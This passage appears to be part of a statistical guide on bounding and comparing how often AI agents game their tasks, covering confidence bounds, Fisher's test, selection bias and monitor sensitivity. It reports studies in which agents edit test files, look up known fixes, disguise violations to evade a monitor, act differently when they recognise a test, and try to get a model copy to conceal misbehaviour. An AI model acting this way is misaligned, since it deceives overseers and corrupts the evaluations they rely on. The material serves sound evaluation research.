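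If the assessor is only 90% sure of the improvement over the predecessor, the method sets a floor on the worst-case expected rate that no number of clean runs can lower. With a Beta(2, 98) prior, that floor is 0.54%. But 1,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.30% without any prior, so a tester with that many runs is better off ignoring the predecessor.

Giving the old results less weight is sensible but easy to do wrongly. Scaling Beta(2, 98) down to a tenth gives Beta(0.2, 9.8), which still has an average of 2%. But after 100 clean runs, the limit is 0.9% instead of 2.4%. Trusting the old model's gaming record less therefore makes the new model look better, because the scaled prior again piles up near zero. Adding a tenth of the old results to a uniform prior avoids this and gives a limit of 3.0%.

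Another option is a mixture prior, such as half Beta(2, 98) and half uniform. *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a theorem on how mixtures reduce conflict between prior and data. If the new model games 10 of 100 runs, the weight on the predecessor falls from 50% to 20%, and the data largely determine the estimate. After 100 clean runs, the weight on the predecessor rises to 96%, because a count of zero is much less likely under the uniform part. The mixture therefore protects against relying on the predecessor when the new model is clearly worse, but gives almost no protection when the count is zero.

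### Reporting how much the prior matters

A tester who uses a prior should also publish the number of runs, the number of gamed runs and the upper limit calculated without a prior, so that readers can apply a prior of their own. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, advises analysts to document how they chose their priors and notes that analysts tend to understate their uncertainty. For 100 clean runs, a tester can report the limits in one line: "upper limit 2.95% from the data alone, 2.9% with a uniform prior, 1.9% with Jeffreys, 2.4% with Beta(2, 98)".

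One can also work backwards from a conclusion to the prior belief it requires, then judge whether that belief was reasonable. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests asking an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible, which is easier than asking for a complete distribution. If a developer wants to claim a 95% probability that its model never games after seeing 50 clean runs, and the realistic alternative is a 1% rate, the developer must have been 92% sure that the model never games before the first run.

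## Testing whether a new model games less than an old one

The claim that a new model "no longer games" can mean that its gaming rate is zero, below a stated limit, or lower than the old model's. The same runs can support one of these claims without settling the others.

No finite number of runs can show that the rate of gaming is zero, because a low enough positive rate would probably also produce no gaming in that many runs. Evidence that the rate is exactly zero has to come from something other than the count, such as a proof that the tasks contain nothing to exploit.

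A tester needs only the new model's runs to show that its gaming rate is below a limit. Fifty runs with no gaming give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.8%, which supports a claim that the rate is below 6% but not that it is below 1%.

To show that the gaming rate has fallen, the tester needs runs from both models on comparable tasks. A drop from 30 gamed runs in 50 to 15 in 50 is strong evidence of improvement, although the new model still games about a third of the time. A new model with 300 clean runs has a rate below 1%, but those runs don't show that it improved on a model that gamed 0.7% of its runs, as o3 did on HCAST.

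### Fisher's exact test

Suppose that each model attempts 50 tasks once, and that the old model games two of them and the new model none. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the two models have the same rate. In that case the two gamed runs could equally well have been any two of the 100, and the chance that both belong to the old model is

50/100 × 49/99 = 24.7%.

A two-sided test also counts the opposite split, in which both gamed runs come from the new model. This gives a p-value of 0.50, which means that if the models didn't differ, and given the total number of gamed runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

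If each model has 50 runs and the number of gamed runs falls from x to zero, the two-sided p-value is 2 · C(50, x)/C(100, x). This is 0.056 for x = 5 and 0.027 for x = 6. At the usual 5% threshold, a count of zero for the new model is therefore a significant improvement only if the old model gamed at least six of its 50 runs.

A new model can easily have a clean record even if it games as often as the old one. If both models game 2% of their runs and each is tested on 50 runs, the new model has a 36% chance of showing no gaming. In 23% of such comparisons, the old model will show at least one case and the new model none, which looks as if the developer had eliminated the problem.

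A one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, halves these p-values, so five cases would be enough. Using one is legitimate if the tester chose it before seeing the results and has no interest in detecting a rise. But gaming rates sometimes do rise, as in *BAITBENCH*, where a rule against invalid shortcuts increased one model's rate by 8.3 percentage points, according to the paper's own judges.

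Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples. They cite Altham's 1969 result that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which assume that one model performs perfectly and the other as badly as possible. They prefer uniform priors, which can also be used to calculate the probability that one model's rate is lower than the other's. If the old model games in five of 50 runs and the new model in none of 50, the probability that the new model's rate is lower is 98.7%.

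For a fall from two cases to none, the posterior probability that the new model games less is 88%, which sounds much more convincing than a p-value of 0.50. But the uniform priors treat the two rates as independent and give no probability to their being equal. When a developer releases a slightly updated model, no change in the rate is often the main alternative, and the 88% excludes it.

### How many runs it takes to detect a fall

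Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose the old model games 2% of its runs and the new one 0.2%. With 50 runs each, Fisher's test has a power of less than 1 in 2,000 to detect this tenfold improvement, because the old model would have to game at least six of its 50 runs, which it hardly ever does at a 2% rate.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. With one run per task and no correlation between the models, it reduces to

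n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 2% and p₂ = 0.2%, n is roughly 520 runs per model. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is doubtful here because the new model should produce only about one case. An exact calculation gives Fisher's test 78% power with 520 runs per model, so about 550 would be needed for 80%.

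Even if the new model's true rate were zero, the tester would need about 395 runs per model, because the old model has to produce at least six cases for the test to be significant. The number is this large mostly because the old model rarely games. A fall from 30% to 3% is also tenfold, but by the same formula, detecting it takes only about 30 runs per model.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the models are the same. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting broken tests and a written policy against gaming, then checked whether this reduced the share of problems they solved. The share went from 50.6% to 52.5%, with a 95% interval for the change from −5.4 to +9.2 points. With 360 runs in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points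 or more, so Gomez claims only that there was no large effect.

### The size of the fall

Because a p-value doesn't measure how much the rate has fallen, the tester can also report the difference between the two rates, in percentage points, or their ratio. The usual formulas for both work poorly when a count is zero.

The textbook interval for the difference between the two rates squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. If the new model has no recorded cases, its estimated standard error is zero, so the formula treats its rate as known exactly. For a fall from four cases in 50 to none in 50, the interval is 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points, which excludes zero even though Fisher's p-value is 0.12. Newcombe's method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better alternative, builds the interval from the two models' Wilson limits. It gives −0.6 to 18.8 points, which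 allows for a slight rise.

The ratio is the new model's gaming rate divided by the old model's. Möller and Ahrenfeldt show that its standard interval fails when either model has a count of zero, because the standard error includes one divided by each count. As a count shrinks towards zero, the interval's upper limit goes to infinity. The bootstrap has the opposite problem and always puts the ratio at zero when the new model's count is zero.

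They object to researchers who conclude that the ratio can't be estimated when the problem is only that the formula fails on a count of zero. A fall from 10% to 1% can be strong evidence of an effect, so it would be odd if a fall from 10% to 0% in a study of the same size were not.

There is a simple approximate limit for rare gaming when both models have the same number of runs. If the new model's rate is R times the old one's, each gamed run belongs to the old model with probability 1/(1 + R). The chance that all x gamed runs belong to the old model is 1/(1 + R)^x. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

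R = 20^(1/x) − 1.

| Gamed by the old model, of 50 (new model: 0) | Fisher's p, two-sided | Fall in percentage points, 95% interval (Newcombe) | Approximate upper limit on the ratio, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −3.7 to 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.24 | −2.1 to 16.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.6 to 18.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.9 to 21.4 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.027 | 2.4 to 23.8 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 8.7 to 33.0 | 0.35 |

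If the number of gaming cases falls from two to zero, the new model could still be gaming three and a half times as often as the old one. If it falls from six to zero, the data show a reduction of at least about a third. If it falls from five to zero, Newcombe's interval for the difference between the models excludes zero but Fisher's test just misses significance, so a tester should choose the method before looking at the results.

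R depends on how many cases the old model produced, not on the number of runs. If the new model produces none, it takes eight cases from the old model to show that the rate has at least halved, and 32 to show that it has fallen by at least 90%. A drop from six cases to zero is therefore far too little evidence for a developer to claim to have "cut gaming by 90%", whether the six came from 50 runs or 5,000.

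Möller and Ahrenfeldt compared more than a dozen methods for calculating an interval for the ratio or for the odds ratio, which is nearly the same when events are rare. For 2 cases in 20 against 0 in 20, most upper limits lay between 1.4 and 5.3. For 10 in 100 against 0 in 100, they lay between 0.19 and 0.77, so the choice of method still mattered. One crude but transparent option is to count one clean run in the new group as a case and apply the standard formula. This understates the improvement and gives one-sided limits of 3.5 and 0.55 for these two examples.

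The exception was a Bayesian regression, which produced an upper limit of 0.015 for the smallest example. By that limit, a fall from two cases in 20 to none would prove a reduction of more than 98%. Möller and Ahrenfeldt trace the absurdly narrow interval to the regression's use of a coefficient of minus infinity to represent a ratio of zero, and they advise caution with this method.

They recommend one-sided intervals, which make sense because a zero count can't rule out any ratio near zero, however small, so only the upper limit is informative. One of their own reasons is weaker, because it assumes that the true ratio is zero, which a zero count can't establish.

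### Pairing by task

If both models attempt the same tasks, the tester can compare them task by task. Miller recommends this because models tend to do badly on the same questions. The variance of the difference falls by 2 · Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance measures how much the two models' underlying scores vary together across the n tasks.

Suppose an old model and a new one each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and the old model games 30 and the new one 20. Fisher's test, which doesn't pair the results by task, gives a p-value of 0.14. Suppose also that both models gamed 18 of the tasks, the old one alone gamed 12 and the new one alone gamed 2. McNemar's test uses only the 14 tasks on which the models differed and treats each as a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is 1.3%, so the improvement is significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired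 one.

Pairing the two models' results by task does not help when the new model has no gaming cases, because its results don't vary and so have no covariance with the old model's. McNemar's p-value for a fall from x cases to none is 2 · (1/2)^x, which is 0.063 for five cases and 0.031 for six. These are slightly higher than the p-values from Fisher's test.

With several runs per task, the tester can average the runs on each task and compare the averages, which also accounts for clustering. Suppose there are 20 tasks with ten runs each, and the old model games all ten runs of one task and no others, while the new model never games. Fisher's test on the 200 runs per model gives a p-value of about 0.002. Chandrahas's library has a paired test that randomly flips the sign of each task's difference and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Only one task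 has a difference here, so the total is equally far from zero after every flip, and the p-value is 1.

A fall from ten gamed runs in ten to none in ten is very strong evidence of change on that one task, but the developer may have fixed that behaviour without affecting any other. Even if the new model games none of the tasks, the paired test can't find a significant fall across the pool unless the old model gamed at least six of them.

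### When ten runs are enough

A large enough effect is detectable even in a very small sample. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, published a student project that replicated METR's o3 result with only ten runs per prompt. The number of gamed runs fell from ten to three when the prompt threatened disqualification, a difference with a p-value of 0.003 by Fisher's test.

The student also tried other changes. Explicitly telling o3 that it had to train its own model and couldn't copy the reference one made no difference, and another write-up of the project lists four changes in all. Multiplying the p-value by four to correct for trying several changes gives about 0.012, which is still significant. The result is good evidence that the warning reduced gaming on this task, as judged by a single language model. It can't show whether the warning would work on other tasks, and the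 student calls the effect brittle.

METR's own experiment used the same task and twice as many runs per prompt, but its results are much less clear. METR added four different instructions to the prompt and counted how often o3's first output described a plan to game. Rogero reproduces the rates, which correspond to these counts:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game, of 20 |
|---|---|
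| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help researchers combat Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

The difference between 16 and 14 has a p-value of 0.72. Even the largest gap in the table, between 19 and 14, has a p-value of 0.09 before correcting for its selection from ten possible pairs.

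METR described the effect of asking o3 to use the intended methods, not to cheat or not to reward hack as nearly negligible, but the data don't establish that either. For 16 in 20 runs against 14 in 20, Newcombe's interval runs from a rise of 17 points to a fall of 35. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70% would require about 290 runs per prompt. The experiment does show that none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour, since even 14 in 20 has a lower Wilson limit of 48%.

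Very small samples can also make an ineffective fix look effective. In preliminary work for *BAITBENCH*, an agent gamed two of three runs when it wasn't told to log its experiments and none of three when it was (p = 0.40). The researchers later tested a stronger instruction on their new tasks, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Agents gamed 35 of 63 runs without this request and 40 of 71 with it. The first result was weak evidence of an effect, but the later one doesn't prove it was chance, because both the tasks and the instruction had changed.

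### Choosing tasks on which the old model was caught

Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the model. A common way to break this assumption is to test the new model on the tasks where the old one gamed.

Suppose an old model has a 5% chance of gaming any task it runs, and is caught gaming ten of 200 tasks. The tester gives those ten tasks to a new model that is exactly as prone to gaming. The new model has a 60% chance of gaming none of them, and so would the old model if it ran them again. If the new model games none, the count falls from ten in ten to none in ten, with a p-value of about 0.00001, even though the underlying rate of gaming hasn't changed.

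The bias is smaller when gaming depends heavily on the task. With an overall gaming rate of 5% and an intracluster correlation ρ of 0.3, an unchanged model's gaming rate would appear to fall from 100% to about 34%. The bias disappears only if ρ is 1.

The remedy is to run the old model again on the chosen tasks and use only those runs as its baseline. In the replication of METR's result, for example, the student chose a task because METR had reported extreme gaming on it, but ran o3 ten more times with the original prompt before testing any changes. It also helps to add some tasks that the old model did not game, because the new model may have stopped gaming the known tasks and started gaming others.

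Choosing models has the same effect as choosing tasks. Gomez screened models with 45 runs each, kept those that gamed at least four, and used the same runs as their baseline. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 19% chance of passing this screen, and if it passes, it will have gamed about 10% of its screening runs on average. Some of its later improvement would be a return to its true rate. This matters for a model that went from four cases to none, but it can't explain the result for Grok 4.5, which went from 17 cases in 45 to none.

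### Comparing many models and reporting the best

A developer may test several versions of a new model and announce the one with the cleanest record. If five versions all game 2% of their runs, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them completes 50 runs without gaming.

When a study tests many conditions, chance alone can make gaming appear to rise or fall. In Gomez's study, a plain instruction not to game seemed to double the gaming rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 11 of 45 runs to 22 of 45. On its own, this difference has a p-value of about 0.03. But the study compared each of eight models with its baseline under four altered conditions, which makes 32 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, one or two of these could be significant by chance even if none of the conditions had any effect.

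One remedy is to use the first round to choose a candidate, then test that candidate again with new runs. The other is to correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is smaller than the one before it, the method raises it to match. A fall from six cases to none has a p-value of 0.027, but if that is the smallest of three p-values, the corrected value is 0.08.

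The correction has to include comparisons that the tester made but didn't report. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after the correction three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the answers to individual questions weren't public, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. Gaming studies with 50 runs per model have much less data, so the correction can more easily make their differences non-significant.

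### Stopping when the count looks good

A tester who checks the results as they come in, and stops once they show an improvement, gives chance several opportunities to produce one.

Suppose the old model's rate is known to be 2% and the new model has the same rate. A tester who applies a one-sided 5% test once, after 500 runs, will wrongly report a fall 2.8% of the time. If the tester instead applies the test after every 50 runs and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to almost 10%. About half of these false alarms come from finding zero cases in the first 150 runs, which is the earliest check at which a count of zero is significant.

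The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs for both models in advance and test once. If runs are expensive enough to make stopping early worthwhile, the tester can plan the checks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each. With ten checks, a threshold of 0.5% each keeps the total false-positive risk at or below 5%. A report should state the stopping rule, because readers can't reconstruct it from the final count.

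### Changing the tasks or the monitor

Developers often repair a loophole between one model and the next, so the new model's lower rate may reflect the repair. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that a model's tendency to game in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another, and that rates vary widely even between planted bugs of the same type, because some are easier to find. This makes a statistical adjustment for the change in tasks hard to justify.

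The remedy is to run both models on the same version of each task, with the same prompt and tools. If the old model is no longer available, the tester can compare results only on tasks that haven't changed. Tools affect which kinds of gaming are easy. Three OpenAI models in Gomez's study had no text editor and accounted for only 1 of the 95 runs in which an agent edited the test files, though they may also have differed from the other models in other ways.

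Changing the monitor or the definition of gaming can lower the measured rate even if behaviour stays the same. On *BAITBENCH*'s task with no real pattern to learn, one language-model judge classed 11.7% of runs as gaming and another classed 21.0%. If a tester had used the stricter judge for the old model and the more lenient one for the new, gaming would have appeared to fall by almost half. Gomez counted any edit to the test files as gaming, even when the agent also submitted a correct solution. The agent did both in 70 of the 193 gamed runs in the four main conditions, and a definition based on the outcome would not count those 70.

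The comparison also depends on how testers search for cases. On RE-Bench, METR first inspected runs with abnormally high scores, then read every run in the three task families where these had revealed gaming. Reading every run turned up far more cases, because many attempts had failed and so had not raised the score. A tester who read every run from the old model but only the high-scoring runs from the new one would see a large fall in detected gaming even if both models gamed equally often.

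To avoid this, the tester should apply the same definition and monitor to both models' transcripts, which usually means rescoring the old ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), the benchmark from which Gomez took the problems, uses three methods to detect gaming: hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files. If the measured rate falls under only one method, the fall may reflect that method rather than a change in the model. Reviewers are also less likely to favour the new model if they don't know which model produced each transcript.

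The same monitor can miss a larger share of the new model's gaming than of the old model's. If both models game 10% of their runs, but the monitor catches 80% of the old model's cases and 40% of the new model's, the measured rate falls from 8% to 4%. METR warns that this could happen if developers train a model against a monitor, because the training also rewards gaming that the monitor can't detect. If blatant cases stopped appearing, METR would want to check more carefully before concluding that the problem was gone. One such check is to have people read a random sample of each model's unflagged runs.

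## Which tasks and which cases a bound covers

The upper bound of 5.8% after fifty clean runs applies only to gaming that the tester would have noticed, on the kind of tasks the tester sampled. An agent's later work may involve different tasks, and reviewers miss some cases of gaming. Either problem can put the true rate far above the bound, and more runs of the same kind would not fix either one.

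### A sample of tasks or a fixed list

Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a larger population, so the bound applies to that population. One can instead treat the tasks as a fixed list and draw conclusions only about that list. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the agency's guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls accuracy across the population "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy". It argues that evaluators should state which one they are estimating, because the two need different intervals.

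The difference lies in what would change if the tester repeated the evaluation. On Miller's view a repeat would use new tasks, so the result varies with the choice of tasks as well as with the agent's behaviour from run to run. With a fixed list, only the second source of variation remains. For T tasks with m runs each, the squared standard error of the observed gaming rate is

larger population: [Var(x) + σ²/m]/T

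fixed list: σ²/(T · m)

where Var(x) is the variance between the tasks' own gaming rates and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. For the larger population the unit of analysis is the task, so the tester works with the T task averages. For the fixed list the unit is the run, and the tester compares it only with other runs of the same task.

If an agent with a gaming rate of 5% and an intracluster correlation ρ of 0.3 runs 20 tasks ten times each, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points for the larger population of tasks and 1.3 points for the fixed list of 20. With 100 runs per task, the figures are 2.7 and 0.4, so extra repeats greatly reduce the error for the list but barely reduce it for the population. Treating the original 200 runs as independent gives 1.5 points, which is too small for the population and slightly too large for the list. *Variance-adaptive confidence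 regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of repeated coding runs with the same pattern. The study's pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends resampling whole problems and never pooling runs. That is good advice for a claim about new problems, but it makes the interval for a fixed list wider than necessary.

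When the count is zero, it matters even more whether the bound covers only the listed tasks or the pool they were drawn from. In the earlier example of 200 clean runs on 20 tasks, the bound is 1.5% for the listed tasks and between 1.5% and 13.9% for the pool, depending on ρ.

Even for the tasks on the list, the 1.5% bound applies only to the average gaming rate. An agent that games each of the 20 tasks 1% of the time still has a 13% chance of producing 200 clean runs, so the tester can't rule out gaming on any single task. Ye describes the same limitation for the share of problems that a model can ever solve. The runs give a useful lower bound on that share, but the upper bound stays close to 100% as long as some problems remain unsolved, because the model might solve them very rarely.

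Ye recommends the fixed-list view for comparing two models on the same published benchmark, and the population view when the problems represent a wider range of work. NIST notes that, on the same data, two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. A developer could therefore truthfully report a significant fall in gaming on a list of tasks even if the same runs don't establish a fall on any other tasks.

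Error bars don't show which tasks a result covers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues draw Wilson intervals for all eight of their settings. Two of the settings use 80 different programming puzzles each, but the sales setting uses a single prompt, which they ran 100 times for each result. The sales intervals cover only that prompt, however narrow they are.

The main objection to Miller's view is that testers almost never draw tasks at random. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by gaming. They took only hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. From SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, they kept 349 tasks after dropping those whose official solution failed in their setup and those whose altered tests could still be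 passed. Such choices can shift the measured rate. Agents gamed more often on SWE-bench tasks that were originally easier, so if the same holds for puzzles, choosing only hard ones lowers the rate.

METR's selection skews its task set in a different direction, because METR tries to make tasks robust to cheating before using them. Finding zero gaming on tasks checked for loopholes is weak evidence about how often agents game unchecked work.

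Miller's view is defensible if the population is all the tasks that the same people would have produced by the same process. The interval then has a clear meaning, but readers usually have a different population in mind. The fixed-list view doesn't require the tasks to be drawn at random, but its conclusion covers only the tasks on the list. Neither view gives a formula for applying a benchmark result to an agent's later work, so the tester has to argue that the benchmark tasks resemble that work.

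### How far the task mix moves the rate

If tasks of type k make up a share w_k of the work and the agent games them at rate p_k, its overall rate is

p = Σ w_k · p_k,

which changes with the shares even if the agent doesn't. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 gamed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, when each had one wrong expected value. Pooling the 349 and 103 tasks would give an overall rate of 59%. Weighting the two benchmarks equally gives 39%, and a workload with one SWE-bench task in ten gives 10%.

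The agent had tools on SWE-bench but not on LiveCodeBench, so those two figures differ in more than their tasks. The prompt is also part of the population a bound covers. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by replacing their loosest instructions with their strictest.

A count of zero can also mislead if the agent's later work has a different mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has 190 clean runs on short tasks and 10 on long ones, each on a different task. Pooling them gives an upper bound of 1.5%. But if half of the agent's later work is long tasks, the ten long runs are almost the only relevant evidence. They are consistent with a rate of up to 26% on long tasks, and so with an overall rate of up to 13%.

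Recent results suggest that this caution is needed for long tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, and it estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes agents from several developers cheating in a sizeable minority of apparently successful runs on long tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the findings, puts the share at 16%, and METR presents its figure as a minimum.

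That 16% is a share of successes, so it isn't a gaming rate as defined here. If an agent appears to succeed in a quarter of its long runs, the gamed successes make up 4% of all its long runs, and any failed attempts at gaming would add to that. Gaming's share of successes also rises as tasks get harder, even when the agent games no more often. Suppose an agent games 2% of its runs, always successfully, and does the rest honestly. Gaming accounts for 4% of its successes if it solves half of the honest runs, and 29% if it solves one in twenty.

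A much higher figure comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Rogero quotes METR's Frontier Risk Report as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to game about 80% of its runs on an early version. This figure includes failed attempts, which can far outnumber successful ones. In another test of the same model, an Anthropic study that Rogero cites documented 18 runs in which the model tried to recover the answer key and two in which it succeeded.

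A third kind of figure comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had a language model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real bugs. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audit is right, the agent had looked up the fix in about 55% of all runs, yet the score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks honestly. The fall in the score therefore greatly understates how often the agent gamed.

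Even the ranking of two models by points lost can depend on the benchmark. The same restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score more than that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, on SWE-bench Multilingual (9.1 points against 7.5) but less on SWE-bench Pro (14.1 against 20.7).

This helps explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models game more. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2026, calls the results mixed, and the original studies support this description. Jain found much more gaming in newer models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found more gaming in stronger models, but newer Claude models gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend, with weaker models gaming more.

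In the last study, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks and measured something different: the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The hidden tests combine features that the visible ones check separately. An agent that memorises the visible tests has a large gap, but so does one that honestly builds parts that don't work together, and weaker models presumably do that more often. The gap also grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A bound estimated from short tasks would miss that growth, whether gaming or incompetence causes it.

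### When the agent recognises a test

Random sampling works because the tester can expect the runs outside the sample to resemble those inside it. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tester can no longer expect this, even if the tasks were drawn at random from the agent's real work.

Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the test runs as tests, never games those, and games at rate p in the other test runs and in actual use. The chance of n clean runs is [1 − (1 − r)p]^n, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is about 3/(n(1 − r)). With 300 clean runs and r = 0.9, the bound is 10%, compared with 1% if the agent recognises no tests. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can limit its rate in actual use.

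The tester rarely knows r. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched their transcripts for places where the model wrote that it might be in a test, and found very few. They treat this count as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and because most developers release only part of a model's reasoning or a summary of it. If the tester uses a lower bound on r in the formula, the resulting limit on p may be too low.

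There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test. In some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The experiment concerned misaligned actions in general, so it is unclear how much recognising a test affects gaming.

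An agent could also game more in tests than in ordinary work, which would make the bound too high. In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the installed copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the published solution. METR also suggests that models may see test tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

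Observing actual use avoids the problem. Rogero describes how the research organisation Transluce reviewed real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. But those behaviours only partly overlap with gaming, and cases are harder to confirm because real sessions have no answer key.

### Gaming that the reviewers miss

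The bounds so far assume that reviewers find every case of gaming. Let s be the detector sensitivity, the share of true cases that the monitor or reviewer flags, and suppose for now that there are no false alarms. A run then produces a flag with probability p · s, and the chance of no flags in n independent runs is (1 − ps)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)]/s ≈ 3/(ns).

A monitor that catches half of all cases (sensitivity s = 0.5) halves the effective number of runs. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is then 2%, instead of the 1% it would be if the monitor caught every case. If people check every flag and sometimes dismiss a real case, s is the share of cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of those that reviewers confirm. For example, if the monitor catches 80% and reviewers confirm 90% of those, s is 72%.

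Testers seldom know s well, and they may have little evidence for estimating it. METR compared two detection methods that together found only five real cases. Both methods found the same two, the language-model monitor alone found two more, and the check for abnormally high scores alone found one.

Each method can roughly test the other. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score check had found, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%. The score check caught two of the monitor's four, or 50%, with an interval from 7% to 93%. If the two methods miss cases independently, the capture-recapture formula that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total number of cases as 4 × 3/2 = 6, one more than the five METR found.

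It is doubtful that the two methods are independent, and if they aren't, both will look better than they are. A blatant, successful exploit is easy for either method to find, while subtle or failed gaming may escape both. METR concluded that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of gaming. It also called its monitor crude and thought a much more accurate one was feasible.

Zhong and colleagues had far more cases, because every pass on their altered tasks is gaming. They used two Claude models as monitors on 193 gamed transcripts from LiveCodeBench and 2,371 from SWE-bench. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the LiveCodeBench transcripts but only 42% to 65% of those from SWE-bench. One agent evaded the monitor by describing its violation of the instructions as "backward compatibility".

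| Detector sensitivity s | Where the value comes from | One-sided 95% bound after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect detection | 1.0% |
| 86% | Zhong and colleagues, lowest on LiveCodeBench | 1.2% |
| 65% | Zhong and colleagues, highest on SWE-bench | 1.5% |
| 42% | Zhong and colleagues, lowest on SWE-bench | 2.4% |
| 9% | METR, lower limit for the monitor | 10.5% |

The last row uses a lower limit on sensitivity that could be wrong, and five known cases are too few to tell a good monitor from a bad one. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the count, which raises the bound to 13%.

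*EvilGenie* found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little improvement. This is compatible with the lower figures for SWE-bench, where the gaming was more elaborate. Together, the results suggest that s depends on the kind of gaming, but a tester who has found no gaming by a new agent doesn't know what kind to expect.

Taking s from an earlier agent is risky for the same reason. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so testers can't assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. A new agent may also hide its gaming better. METR reports that OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

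Checking only the flagged runs doesn't measure a classifier's sensitivity. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about gaming, which shows that the classifier's top results were accurate but not how many cases it missed. Even if all 10 random cases were clean, the upper bound on gaming among the other 2,737 would be 26%, or about 700 cases.

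### False alarms

False alarms push the count the other way. If the monitor flags a share f of the honest runs, the expected share of flagged runs is

q = p · s + (1 − p) · f,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates to estimate how often language models fail.

When gaming is rare, most flags may be false. With f = 2% and s = 50%, an agent that never games produces about six flags in 300 runs, and an agent that games 1% of its runs produces about seven. Chance moves the count by two or three, so we can't tell the two agents apart by their flags.

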